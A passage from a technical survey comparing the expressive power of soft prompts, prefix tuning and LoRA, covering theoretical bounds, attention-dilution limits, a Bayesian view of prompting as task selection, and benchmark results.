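The first example activates only the first neuron, the second activates the first two, and so on. The output weights can therefore be found one example at a time, with each new neuron correcting the error left by the earlier ones. Replacing the old weights of $N$ neurons takes a rank-$N$ update to each MLP matrix, for a total of about $(4N+1)d$ parameters when the layer has about $d$ hidden neurons. The update also changes the first bias vector, which the original LoRA leaves frozen.

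For prompts, Wang and colleagues give a lower bound by constructing datasets of $N<d$ examples that need at least $N$ prompt tokens, or $Nd$ parameters. The examples end in different tokens, so the prompt contributes a different vector to each. Fitting the dataset requires these $N$ vectors to be linearly independent. Each is a weighted average of the same $n$ value vectors, one from each prompt token, so they span at most $n$ dimensions, and $n$ must be at least $N$. The theorem is stated for every one-layer transformer, but the MLP layer that always returns zero is again a counterexample.

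These two bounds do not show that LoRA needs fewer parameters than prompts. Prompts need at least on the order of $Nd$ parameters and LoRA needs at most on the order of $Nd$, so both might need the same amount. For five examples with 768 coordinates, the prompt needs at least 3,840 parameters and the LoRA construction uses about 16,000, so the bounds allow a prompt about four times smaller than the LoRA update. LoRA could hardly need far fewer than $Nd$ parameters in general, because the outputs themselves contain $Nd$ numbers. The methods do differ on the shared-token datasets, where no number of prompt parameters is enough.

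Wang and colleagues suggest that their lower bound partly explains why prompt tuning does worse in practice than LoRA with a similar number of parameters. Prompts may also be harder to train. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, calls a soft prompt "a weaker optimisation lever than LoRA". The training signal must pass back through every frozen layer to reach the prompt, while LoRA has trainable weights in every layer, including some close to the output.

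The comparison also depends on which weights LoRA changes. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) compares prefix tuning with LoRA on the attention matrices, leaving the MLP layers frozen. For a given input, it counts how many new directions each method can add to the value vectors in one layer. A rank-$r$ update to the value matrix can add at most $r$ directions, and no more than the number of linearly independent tokens in the input, because the update acts only through those tokens. A prefix can add one direction for each of its vectors until no unused directions remain. A prefix of 16 vectors can therefore add more directions than a rank-8 update, but fewer than a rank-64 update if the input has enough linearly independent tokens.

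In experiments with LLaMA-2 on GSM8K, prefix tuning reached 50% accuracy with 46% fewer parameters than LoRA, so methods that leave the model's weights unchanged don't always need more parameters than LoRA. Prompt tuning at the input layer brought only modest gains on the reasoning benchmarks that Gupta and colleagues tried.

A prefix in a single layer would still fail on the two-example datasets, even with freely chosen keys and values. The prefix would contribute the same vector to the shared token in both examples, so the cone argument would apply as before. An MLP layer avoids this limit because it acts after attention has combined the shared token with its context, which gives the two examples different vectors.

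### What changes with more layers

In a deeper transformer, the shared token usually enters the second layer as two different vectors, so its queries differ and the prompt can affect the two examples differently. The cone argument therefore covers only a single layer. Wang and colleagues leave open whether it extends to several layers, and prove a different kind of limit based on invertibility.

Suppose that in every layer, both the attention block and the ReLU part of the MLP layer have Lipschitz constants below 1. Each step adds to its input a term that changes less than the input does, so each step is invertible. The whole transformer is therefore invertible too, which means two different sequences never produce the same output. As a result, the transformer cannot memorise a dataset that requires identical outputs for two different inputs.

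Invertibility alone does not guarantee this conclusion, because it applies to the whole sequence, including the prompt's positions, whose outputs the task ignores. Two different inputs could in principle give the same outputs at the input's positions and differ only in the outputs at the prompt's positions. To exclude this, an appendix to the paper assumes that output differences at the prompt's positions are at most a fixed multiple of those at the input's positions. Causal models do not need this assumption, because the input cannot affect the outputs at the prompt's positions.

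Most tasks also don't require exactly equal outputs, so an invertible transformer could still be a good classifier. A classifier has to give thousands of different texts the same label, but their output vectors can differ slightly as long as that label scores highest for each.

The Lipschitz conditions are strong as well. For a single head that reads $M$ tokens, prompt included, Wang and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant by

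$$\big(1+8\sqrt{M}\,D^2\,\|W_k^\top W_q\|_2\big)\,\|W_v\|_2,$$

where $D$ is an upper limit on the spectral norm of the whole sequence, written as a matrix. Take 100 tokens of length 1 and let $\|W_k^\top W_q\|_2=1$. If all the tokens are perpendicular to one another, $D$ is 1 and the bracket equals 81. If they all point the same way, $D$ is 10 and the bracket is 8,001. To guarantee invertibility from this bound, the value and output matrices together would have to shrink every vector by more than that factor. The true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller than the bound, and Wang and colleagues name a tighter one as a task for later work.

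Since $D$ covers the prompt too, prompt vectors with larger norms raise the bound and can take the model outside the theorem's conditions, so the limit holds only for prompts of restricted norm. Wang and colleagues measured how prompt norms changed during training on LLaMA-7B. They trained ten-token prompts, starting from the embeddings of ordinary vocabulary tokens, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to translate English to French. The prompt's spectral norm grew on both tasks, and on the sentence task it kept growing until the loss levelled off.

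The paper interprets this growth in the prompt vectors' length as a sign that the prompt is overcoming the limit on its capacity. The evidence for that is thin, because the paper reports no Lipschitz constants for LLaMA-7B, and the model may never have met the theorem's conditions. LLaMA-7B also normalises every vector before attention, so making a prompt vector ten times longer leaves its keys and values in the first layer practically unchanged. The extra length matters in later layers, because each layer adds its output to the original vector, and a longer vector changes direction less as it passes through the model.

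## Why a prompt cannot redirect a given attention head

Wang and colleagues chose inputs that would make the prompt fail, but Petrov and colleagues found a limit that applies to every input. A prefix can draw a head's attention away from the input tokens, but it takes the same fraction from each of them. A token that gets twice as much attention as another without the prefix still gets twice as much with it. The limit also applies to hard and soft prompts, because in a causal model each has an equivalent prefix.

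### How a prefix dilutes attention

Consider one token that attends to $p$ input tokens. Let $e_j$ be the exponential of its score against token $j$, and let $E=e_1+\dots+e_p$. Without a prefix, token $j$ gets the weight $e_j/E$. A prefix vector $s$ adds its own exponential $e_0$ to the denominator. The numerators stay the same, because each depends only on two input tokens and the frozen query and key matrices. The new weight of token $j$ is therefore

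$$\frac{e_j}{e_0+E}=(1-a)\,\frac{e_j}{E},\qquad a=\frac{e_0}{e_0+E},$$

where $a$ is the share of attention that the prefix takes. If the head returned $t$ before, its output is now a mixture, as in the two-example proof:

$$a\,W_vs+(1-a)\,t.$$

Suppose three input tokens have exponentiated attention scores of 6, 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding a prefix with an exponentiated score of 10 takes half the attention and reduces their weights to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If the tokens' values are 10, 20 and 30, the head's output without the prefix is 15. A prefix with a value of 5 changes the output to 10.

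Changing the query and key matrices can move each score separately. Lowering the first token's score by 1.79 and raising the third's by the same amount changes the exponentials to 1, 3 and 6. The weights become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the output rises from 15 to 25. For this one input, a prefix can also produce an output of 25 if it takes half the attention and has a value of 35.

The difference appears with a second input whose tokens have the same scores as before but the values 30, 20 and 10. The original head returns 25 and the reweighted head returns 15, so the new matrices have swapped the outputs for the two inputs. No prefix can do that, because the scores are the same for both inputs, so the prefix takes the same share of attention from each and adds the same amount to each output. The second output therefore stays above the first, however long the prefix is.

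A prefix pulls every output of an attention layer towards a fixed point. If the prefix has a value of 20 and receives half the attention, an output of 15 rises to 17.5 and an output of 25 falls to 22.5. The paper's abstract is therefore slightly imprecise when it says that prompts can only bias the outputs "in a fixed direction".

The limit applies to each head separately, and a layer usually has several. Suppose one head gives most of its attention to the first input token and another gives most to the second. A prefix that takes 99% of the attention in the first head and almost none in the second makes the layer's output depend mainly on the second token. So a prefix can change which head most affects the layer's output, even though it cannot redirect any one head.

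The derivation assumes that the input tokens reach the head unchanged. This holds in the first layer, but later layers receive vectors that the prefix has altered, so their attention patterns can shift.

### A check on LLaMA, and prompts that come last

Petrov and colleagues tested both formulas on a head in LLaMA's first layer, using a one-vector prefix and a line of text from a dataset of tables with written descriptions. When they rescaled the attention on the text to add up to one, it matched the pattern without a prefix. The head's outputs also matched the formula's predictions. The formulas follow from their assumptions by algebra, so this agreement shows that LLaMA's first layer meets those assumptions. One reason is that LLaMA's attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, so shifting the text to make room for a prompt doesn't change them. In a model with absolute positional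 encodings, a soft prompt gives every input token a new position, which can change the scores.

Placing the prompt after the text makes a bigger difference. A soft token at the end has its own query, which an engineer can choose freely. At that position, the head can attend to the text in any proportions its key matrix allows, and later layers can use its output. Petrov and colleagues note that their results don't necessarily hold for hard or soft prompts in this position, and they leave open whether such prompts are more expressive. The results do hold for learned vectors that replace the final positions at every layer, because these vectors overwrite the information those positions have gathered from the text.

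### Long prefixes that act like short ones

Each vector in a longer prefix can push the head's output in its own direction, and the mixture of these directions can change with the input.

To see whether trained prefixes use this freedom, Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix for GPT-2 to recognise emotions in short texts. They measured how the last input token, where the model makes its prediction, divided its prefix attention among the ten vectors. In the first layer, the division hardly changed from text to text, so the ten vectors had almost the same effect as one. The division varied more in some other layers. In the third, the attention on three of the ten positions changed considerably.

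In the first layer, the division can depend only on the last token and its position, since the earlier text affects all ten shares equally. That leaves little room for variation in the first layer but doesn't explain the later ones. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the requirements on each vector conflict, because its key has to attract attention while its value has to push the output in a useful direction. Li and Liang's version of prefix tuning removes this conflict by learning keys and values independently, so repeating the measurement with it would test the explanation.

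### Sorting, adding and counting

Petrov and colleagues then looked for tasks that prefixes fail to learn. They trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits between 0 and 7 into ascending order, and it got 91% of the sequences entirely right. Next they tried to make it sort in descending order. Retraining all the weights achieved 85%, while a one-vector prefix achieved 0%, averaged over ten runs.

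The original model attends mainly to the smallest digits in the input when it writes the first digit of its answer. Retraining reverses this pattern, but with the prefix the model still attends to the zeros. Given 2 6 0 1 4 6 3 0 1 2, the model with the prefix began its answer with 0 0 0 1 3 instead of the correct 6 6 4 3 2.

The derivation alone doesn't prove that the prefix had to fail, because the largest digits still receive a little attention. They therefore contribute slightly to the head's output, and a suitable MLP layer could amplify that contribution. But the frozen MLP layer had only learned to produce ascending answers.

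Prefixes did much better when the model had already learned the task. Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer model with four heads on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to every digit, and adding two to every digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to perform, and without a prefix the model did each about a quarter of the time. With a one-vector prefix for a task, it did that task between 90% and 98% of the time. One head attended to the smallest digits first, one to the largest first, and two went through the input in order, so the model already had every attention pattern it needed.

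According to the paper, attention computes all four answers at once, and the prefix shifts the part of the vector that determines which answer the MLP layer outputs. Its evidence is that the attention outputs for ten inputs form a separate cluster for each prefix. But some clustering is inevitable, because a prefix pulls all outputs towards one point. The clusters also don't show that the MLP layer uses them to select a task. A prefix could instead select a task by taking most of the attention in the heads that serve the other three tasks. Either mechanism fits the view that prompts select among abilities learned in pretraining.

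An experiment with a deeper model, trained on the same four tasks, showed that prefixes can also combine abilities. (The paper lists 40 layers for this model but four for a later comparison model trained in the same way, so the 40 may be a misprint.) With a prefix of twelve vectors, it sorted the digits and then added one to each with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% accuracy on double histogram, a task that replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3 0 0 1 becomes 1 2 2 1. Yet a transformer with two layers and two heads can solve this task exactly if it has the right weights.

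### Failures that the attention limit does not explain

Petrov and colleagues repeated the experiment in models with 4, 16 and 32 layers, using prefixes of 10, 50 and 100 vectors. None of them learned double histogram. A closely related task replaces a digit with zero if it occurs fewer times than the first number in the sequence. The 100-vector prefixes reached about 50% on this task in the two larger models, even though it requires counting and none of the four pretraining tasks does. Petrov and colleagues concede that combining known skills may not fully explain which tasks a prefix can learn.

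Some of the failures probably come from training rather than from what prefixes can express. In the 32-layer model, a 50-vector prefix failed to learn three of the four tasks that the model already knew, while a ten-vector prefix learned them. A longer prefix should be able to do roughly what a shorter one does, so gradient descent probably missed a solution. This was a single run, because the largest models took a lot of compute to train, but it is a reason to be cautious about the other zero scores.

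A prefix also has far fewer parameters than a whole model, so Petrov and colleagues compared it with LoRA at the same parameter count. On double histogram, a rank-one LoRA update to the MLP layers of a four-layer model reached 92%, while a twelve-vector prefix reached 0%. The number of parameters therefore cannot explain the prefix's failure.

The comparison also casts doubt on attention as the explanation for the prefix's failure. LoRA trained only the MLP layers and left every query and key matrix frozen. This changed the vectors that later attention layers received, which was enough to learn the task. Petrov and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper that the prefix failed because double histogram required new attention patterns, but they omitted this remark from the comparison in the revised version. A prefix can also change what later layers receive, but only by mixing its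 own values into each head's output, whereas a trained MLP layer can transform each token's vector in a new way.

In another experiment, the model had to memorise words. Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer on 4,921 English words and their German translations until it got 99.3% right. They then tried to switch it to Spanish:

| Method | Trainable parameters | Training steps | Spanish words correct |
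|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix of 66 vectors | 67,584 | 100,000 | 0.18% |
| Rank-four LoRA | 66,780 | 50,000 | 94.8% |

The prefix got only about ten words right, all of them the same in both languages, such as "solar" and "orbital". The test reused the training words to measure memory. This task depends more on storing new facts than on finding new attention patterns, so it reveals a second weakness of prefixes. However, it doesn't isolate the benefit of training MLP layers, because the LoRA parameter count is consistent with updating every weight matrix in the model, including those in attention.

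### What one soft token can specify

A transformer built for prompting can do without new attention patterns. Petrov and colleagues, for example, built one that reads one prompt token and one input token. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, one soft token can select any of the $V^V$ maps from input token to output token, while one hard token can select at most $V$ of them.

With four tokens, numbered 0 to 3, there are 256 maps. Take the one that sends 0 to 2, 1 to 0, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The soft token lists the four answers, each divided by four:

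$$s=(0.5,\ 0,\ 0.75,\ 0.25).$$

The transformer represents the input token 2 as $(0,0,1,0)$. One attention head copies the soft token, another copies the input token, and their sum is $(0.5,\,0,\,1.75,\,0.25)$. The MLP then subtracts 1 from every coordinate and applies ReLU, which leaves $(0,\,0,\,0.75,\,0)$. It adds up the coordinates to get 0.75 and converts that into the output token 3. The two heads attend to the same positions whatever the tokens are, so the construction never has to redirect attention.

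A similar transformer can generate any of the $V^N$ sequences of $N$ tokens in response to one soft token, but at most $V$ of them in response to one hard token.

LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the number of maps has more than 144,000 digits. The soft token would need 32,000 coordinates, one for each possible input, but LLaMA-7B's vectors have 4,096. Longer inputs also require extreme precision. When the input has two tokens, each coordinate has to encode a whole map from the second token to the answer, so it needs $V^V$ distinguishable values. That is 256 values for the four-token vocabulary, but LLaMA's vocabulary would require over 144,000 decimal places.

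Petrov and colleagues describe the soft token as a lookup table and point out that anyone who had such a table would not need a learning algorithm. They also note that language models are usually trained on ordinary tokens, so they are not trained to use tables of this kind.

### From "strictly" to "potentially" less expressive

Petrov and colleagues posted the paper on 30 October 2023 and revised it on 9 April 2024. In the first version's abstract, they called soft prompting and prefix tuning "strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning" and concluded that these methods "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". In the revised abstract, they softened these phrases to "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to learn". The version published at the ICLR conference also uses the softer wording.

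Neither version gives a reason for the change. One likely reason is that Petrov and colleagues had meanwhile proved that long enough prefixes can make a suitable transformer a universal approximator, which the revised version mentions in a footnote. Petrov's thesis doesn't discuss the change of wording, but it is the closest he comes to explaining it. He recalls setting out to show that prompting has a fundamental limit. The attention result did not rigorously prove this, so he looked for two functions that no prompts could make the same transformer compute. He found none, and writes, "I would eventually prove myself wrong".

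The revision is incomplete because the April version's introduction still calls full fine-tuning "strictly more powerful" and says that prompts and prefixes cannot teach a model completely new behaviours.

The stronger claim implies that retraining can reproduce everything a prefix can do, which is false even for a single attention head. A head that receives a single token and no prefix, as in Hsu and Lai's experiments, can compute only a linear function of that token, however long its weights are trained. With a prefix, the share $a$ depends on the token, so the output can be nonlinear. But retraining can swap the outputs of 15 and 25, which no prefix can do. Each method can produce functions that the other cannot, so "potentially less expressive" is the more defensible description.

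## The view that prompts select abilities learned in pretraining

Genewein and colleagues' view of a prompt as evidence rests on the idea that a network trained on many tasks learns to work out which task it is facing. The universality proofs and the attention limit, by contrast, don't depend on what a transformer learns in training, because the proofs use weights chosen for the purpose and the limit holds for any weights.

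### How training on many tasks leads to Bayesian prediction

A task, in this theory, is a random source of sequences, described by a parameter $\tau$. For a coin, $\tau$ is the probability of heads. Pretraining draws a task from a distribution $P(\tau)$, draws a sequence $x$ from that task, adjusts the network to predict each symbol from the earlier ones, and then starts again with a new task. The network never receives $\tau$, so its training data follow the mixture

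$$\xi(x)=\int P(x\mid\tau)\,P(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Training minimises the log loss, which is $-\log\pi(x)$ if the network gives the sequence the probability $\pi(x)$. On average, this exceeds the loss of the mixture itself by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\log\frac{\xi(x)}{\pi(x)}\right]\ge0,$$

and the excess is zero only when $\pi$ and $\xi$ agree. A flexible enough network, trained for long enough, therefore makes almost the same predictions as the mixture:

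$$\xi(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\int P(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n},\tau)\,P(\tau\mid x_{1:n})\,d\tau.$$

This is an average of all the tasks' predictions, each weighted by the posterior $P(\tau\mid x_{1:n})$, the probability of that task given the symbols so far. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, and its weights need not contain anything like a list of tasks.

A prompt $s$ comes at the start of the sequence, so it replaces the original distribution over tasks with

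$$P(\tau\mid s)\propto P(s\mid\tau)\,P(\tau).$$

It can make a task more or less probable, but a task that had probability zero in pretraining stays at zero.

### One coin, and a mixture of two

Suppose a model is pretrained on flips of coins of every bias, all equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the Bayesian prediction for heads is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, known as Laplace's rule. To make the model predict like a single coin of bias 0.7, an engineer can prompt it with 70 heads and 30 tails. It then predicts heads with probability 71/102, or about 0.70. The prompt also makes the prediction more stable, since one more tail lowers it only to 71/103, about 0.69, while without a prompt a single tail lowers it from 1/2 to 1/3. With 7,000 heads and 3,000 tails in the prompt, the prediction is within 0.0001 of 0.7.

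Now suppose the target is a bag with equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one with bias 0.2 and the other with bias 0.8. Each sequence comes from a single coin drawn from the bag. The ideal predictor starts at 0.5 and quickly identifies the coin, because every head multiplies the odds in favour of the second kind by four and every tail divides them by four. No sequence of flips makes the pretrained model do this. A prompt with more heads than tails favours one coin and will be wrong about half the sequences. A balanced prompt convinces the model that the coin is fair:

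| Flips after the prompt | Ideal predictor for the bag | Pretrained model, no prompt | After 50 heads and 50 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The general reason is that the posterior can have only one peak. With a uniform prior, its logarithm is, up to a constant,

$$k\log\tau+(n-k)\log(1-\tau),$$

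which curves downwards everywhere. To represent the bag, the posterior would need one peak at 0.2, another at 0.8 and a valley between them. More flips make the mismatch worse, since they narrow the single peak.

### What pretraining has to contain

Genewein and colleagues show that a sufficiently long hard prompt can make an ideal Bayesian predictor near-optimal if the target is a single task and pretraining gave that task positive probability.

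They also describe two kinds of target for which prompting may fail. One is a mixture of tasks, like the bag of coins, even if pretraining covered every task in it. The other is a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in pretraining, such as predicting a source that strictly alternates between heads and tails. The coin predictor uses only the number of heads and tails, so after any number of alternating flips its prediction is still about 0.5. A coin whose exact bias never came up in training is not new in this sense, because the model has learned to handle coins of any bias.

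Both limits depend on the pretraining distribution. If pretraining used only coins of bias 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both equally likely, and the posterior would keep its two peaks. Prompts usually narrow the range of plausible tasks, but they can also widen it. Suppose 99% of the training coins are fair and 1% always land tails. After seven tails in a row, the model's probability that the coin always lands tails rises from 1% to 56%.

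In a more elaborate construction, every pretraining sequence starts with a short program describing a mixture of coins, followed by flips from that mixture. An engineer can then select any of these mixtures by writing its program in the prompt. Genewein and colleagues call this artificial and see no connection with how companies train large models. The connection may be closer than they suggest, since ordinary text often describes a task and then shows someone doing it, and a person can tell a chatbot in one sentence that a bag holds two kinds of coin.

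Solomonoff's predictor, a theoretical mixture of all computable distributions, is the extreme case. For any computable target distribution, some prompt brings the predictor close to it, so the distinction between selecting a behaviour and teaching it disappears. The known prompts are samples from the target, and they have to be longer when more accuracy is required. Whether short prompts would work is an open problem.

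Nobody can write down the pretraining distribution of a real language model, and Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what counts as new. This makes the view difficult to refute, because whenever a prompt succeeds, a defender can say that the ability must have been somewhere in the training data. The coin experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters choose all the data given to the network.

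### Prompting networks that predict coin flips

Genewein and colleagues trained two small networks, a transformer with a single attention layer and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), on sequences of 100 flips from coins of random bias. They then tuned each network on sequences of 50 flips from a target source and tested it on sequences of 200.

They compared four kinds of prefix, each six positions long and placed only at the input. The first, a hard prefix, was the best of all 64 sequences of six coin flips. In the second, each position held a blend of heads and tails, such as 30% heads, and in the third, any two real numbers. The fourth was a soft prompt of six vectors with 128 coordinates each, inserted after the embedding. They also tried training all the weights, training only the embedding or output layers, and, for the transformer, a rank-four LoRA update to the attention matrices.

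When the target was a single coin of bias 0.2, the soft prompt was the only prefix that made either network optimal, though most of the weight-tuning methods also did very well. The six-flip hard prefix could not be optimal. By Laplace's rule, the closest it can bring the first prediction to 0.2 is 2/8, and a single head then raises the prediction to 3/9.

When the target was the bag of two coins, no prefix matched the ideal predictor, even when lengthened to 25 positions, though the soft prompt still improved on the untuned network. Training all the weights did match the ideal predictor, as did LoRA on the transformer and two of the methods that trained the LSTM's embedding or output layers.

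The outcome agrees with the Bayesian account, but the proof covers only prompts made of flips. The failure with soft prompts is an experimental result and could have other causes. Petrov and colleagues' attention limit applies to the transformer because it has one attention layer, but it can't explain why the LSTM also failed.

### Where soft prompts go beyond the Bayesian account

In the single-coin experiment, six soft vectors achieved a result that no sequence of six flips can. Genewein and colleagues plotted the networks' internal states in two dimensions and found that one axis tracked the number of flips so far and the other tracked the ratio of heads to tails. A soft prompt can therefore probably push the network straight to a state that would normally take many more flips to reach. The network still learned the resulting behaviour in pretraining, so the account only needs to allow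 a short prompt to carry more evidence than the same number of flips.

The experiment's tiny vocabulary may explain some of the soft prompts' advantage. It has only two tokens, so the embedding maps even a prefix of arbitrary real numbers into a two-dimensional subspace, while the soft prompt can use all 128 dimensions. In large language models, by contrast, the vocabulary is usually bigger than the embedding dimension.

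A soft prompt made the untrained transformer, whose weights were random, predict nearly as well as the ideal predictor, both for coins of random bias and for the bag of two coins. This result is harder to reconcile with the view that prompts select pretrained abilities, because the network had learned nothing from data. It is in line with Hsu and Lai's theorem about random weights. However, performance fell off rapidly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning, whereas the soft prompt for the pretrained transformer kept working with little loss up to 200. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

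The Bayesian account therefore describes how a prompt works when it acts as evidence. A soft prompt can also exploit the network's circuitry directly, and Genewein and colleagues say the limits of this second mechanism are unclear.

### Why larger models are easier to prompt

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), the first study of prompt tuning as a method in its own right, contains some of the best evidence that pretraining matters. Lester and colleagues tuned prompts of 100 vectors for T5 models of five sizes and tested them on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE. Small models did much worse with a tuned prompt than with retrained weights. The gap shrank with model size and closed at 11 billion parameters, even though the prompt had over 20,000 times fewer parameters than the model. The largest model also did well with a prompt of a single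 vector, and its results hardly depended on the prompt's starting values.

We would expect this if prompts select abilities learned in pretraining, because a larger model has learned more and leaves less for the prompt to supply. But larger models differ in other ways too, and another of the experiments better isolates the effect of training. T5 was originally trained to fill in gaps in a text, and every output began with a special marker. Lester and colleagues suspected that a prompt could not easily override this behavior. They trained the models further to continue ordinary text, for at most 10% of the original number of training steps, and then froze them. Prompts then worked better at every model size.

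Without the extra training, only two of the five models worked well. The medium-sized ones scored 0% on many tasks because they never learned to output a valid label, and instead copied parts of the input or returned nothing. The architecture, the tasks and the tuning method were the same in both cases, so the difference came from pretraining. However, the prompts failed to change an output habit, which is different from failing to supply a missing skill. Retraining the weights easily overcame the habit.

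Li and Liang worked with much smaller models, and in their experiments a prompt at the input layer alone did much worse than a full prefix, which has vectors at every layer. When turning tables into text with between 50 and 500 training examples, prefix tuning beat retraining the whole model by 2.9 BLEU points on average, and its lead shrank as the data grew. On a news summarisation task with 225,000 examples, retraining scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference summaries, compared with 36.05 for a prefix with 2% as many parameters as the model and 35.05 for one with 0.1%.

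Prefixes also worked better than retraining on new topics. Li and Liang tuned GPT-2 Medium on nine topics from WebNLG, a task that involves turning database facts into sentences, and tested it on five others. The prefix scored 45.6 BLEU on the new topics and the retrained model scored 27.7, although the retrained model did slightly better on the original nine. This is consistent with the idea that a prefix uses general abilities that retraining can damage. However, adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted between the frozen layers, scored 48.3 on the new topics. The benefit therefore seems to come from leaving the pretrained weights unchanged, whether or not the method uses a prompt.

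### Can a prefix teach reasoning?

Gupta and colleagues challenge the view most directly, claiming that a model can learn to reason from a prefix alone. Using a method they call ReasonCACHE, they trained prefixes for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long worked solutions and tested the model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The best prefix scored 41.92% (83 correct answers), higher than both LoRA and full retraining. With so few questions, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

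They also forced the model to answer after 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The prefix produced responses 34% shorter than those of the fully retrained model, so it may have gained some points by finishing within the limit. That can't fully explain its higher score, because the model with LoRA produced even shorter responses and scored lower. On AIME, a set of harder competition problems, the prefix left the score at its original level of about 13%, while changing the weights reduced it to about 10%. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the training data, from which they had removed all solutions longer than 4,096 tokens.

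On GSM8K, a prefix matched LoRA with 46% fewer parameters, but that count includes only the vectors that remain after training. In the version that worked best, an auxiliary network generated these vectors during training and was then discarded. Using this network raised accuracy at every prefix size, especially for small prefixes. Gupta and colleagues also describe the LoRA baseline in two ways, as an update to the key and value matrices and as the best of several placements, some of which include the MLP layers. If the first description is correct, the comparison leaves out the weights that matter most in the two-example theorem.

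These results don't settle whether the prefix taught the model anything, because Qwen2.5 had seen a great deal of mathematics and science in pretraining, and the comparison includes no task that was certainly absent from it. Measurements on LLaMA-2 are more suggestive. For each attention head in the final layer, Gupta and colleagues found the few directions that account for 90% of the variation in the value vectors. Typically, 70% to 90% of the learned prefix lay outside those directions. The prefix therefore adds content that the pretrained model hardly uses, which does not fit the view that prompts only switch on existing abilities. But adding a new direction does not by itself give the model a new skill, because the frozen layers above still determine its effect.

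In a small theoretical example, a prefix adds a rule that the weights did not contain. All the input tokens are multiples of one vector, and the layer has to return one output for positive multiples and a different, perpendicular one for negative multiples. Two prefix vectors can do this. Positive tokens match the key of one, negative tokens match the key of the other, and the values of the two vectors hold the two outputs. LoRA applied to the attention matrices fails because every value vector still lies on a single line. The example has no MLP layer, but a trained one after attention would also solve the task, since attention already gives the two classes different vectors.

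### Learning from a single problem

Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026), in *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, trained each prompt on just one mathematics problem, for ten steps. The model answered the problem eight times, and the training rewarded answers that agreed with the majority. It then used the tuned prompt, which they call a latent memory, on other problems. They did this with soft prompts of 20 vectors, with prefixes and with rank-16 LoRA updates to the attention and MLP layers. The table gives the percentage of competition problems solved with the best memory of each kind:

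| Method | Trainable parameters | Llama-3.1-8B, AMC23 | Llama-3.1-8B, AIME24 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC23 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | none | 20 | 3.3 | 50 | 10 |
| Soft prompt | about 0.08 million | 32.5 | 10 | 65 | 20 |
| Prefix | about 4 to 6.5 million | 30 | 10 | 55 | 13.3 |
| LoRA | about 40 million | 30 | 6.7 | 62.5 | 10 |

(The paper prints 6.5 billion parameters for the Llama prefix. That is almost certainly a misprint for million, which would correspond to about 100 prefix vectors.)

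These gains fit the selection view better than any other result on language models. The reward came from the model's own answers, so the training added no outside information about which answers were right. A single problem also can't contain much of what the model needs to solve the others. The improvement must come mostly from abilities the model already had but did not use reliably.

The ranking of the methods is less certain. Each problem counts for 2.5 points on AMC23 and 3.3 on AIME24, so some of the differences amount to a single problem. Dorovatas and colleagues also chose the best memory by its score on the same problems reported in the table, which inflates every method's scores. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, they chose memories using small subsets and then tested them on the whole set. The soft prompt raised Qwen's score from 67% to 73.4%, compared with 68.6% for LoRA, but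 left Llama's unchanged at 45%.

In a more realistic test, the model received the problems one at a time and reused the prompt from the most similar earlier problem. A separate verifier model then chose between the answers generated with and without the prompt. This raised Qwen's scores to as much as 62.5% on AMC23 and 13% on AIME24. When the verifier chose between two unprompted answers, the scores were 57% and 16%, so the verifier may account for much of the gain.

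Every soft prompt in a causal model has an equivalent prefix, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) also proves, so a long enough prefix could have copied the best soft prompt. Gradient descent did not find that prefix in ten steps, so soft prompts still beat prefixes. The reason may be that the soft prompt has far fewer numbers to adjust and that the frozen layers keep its effects close to those of real text.

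### Why prefixes lag behind LoRA

If prompts are good at selecting, they should do well on familiar tasks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found that they often don't. (This is Haonan Wang's group, not the one that proved the universality theorem.) They tuned two chat models on three classification benchmarks, using only one example of each class. Accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

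| Model | Benchmark | Prefix tuning | LoRA | Full retraining | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | GoEmotions | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | DBpedia | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | BigBench | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GoEmotions | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | DBpedia | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | BigBench | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 76.6 |

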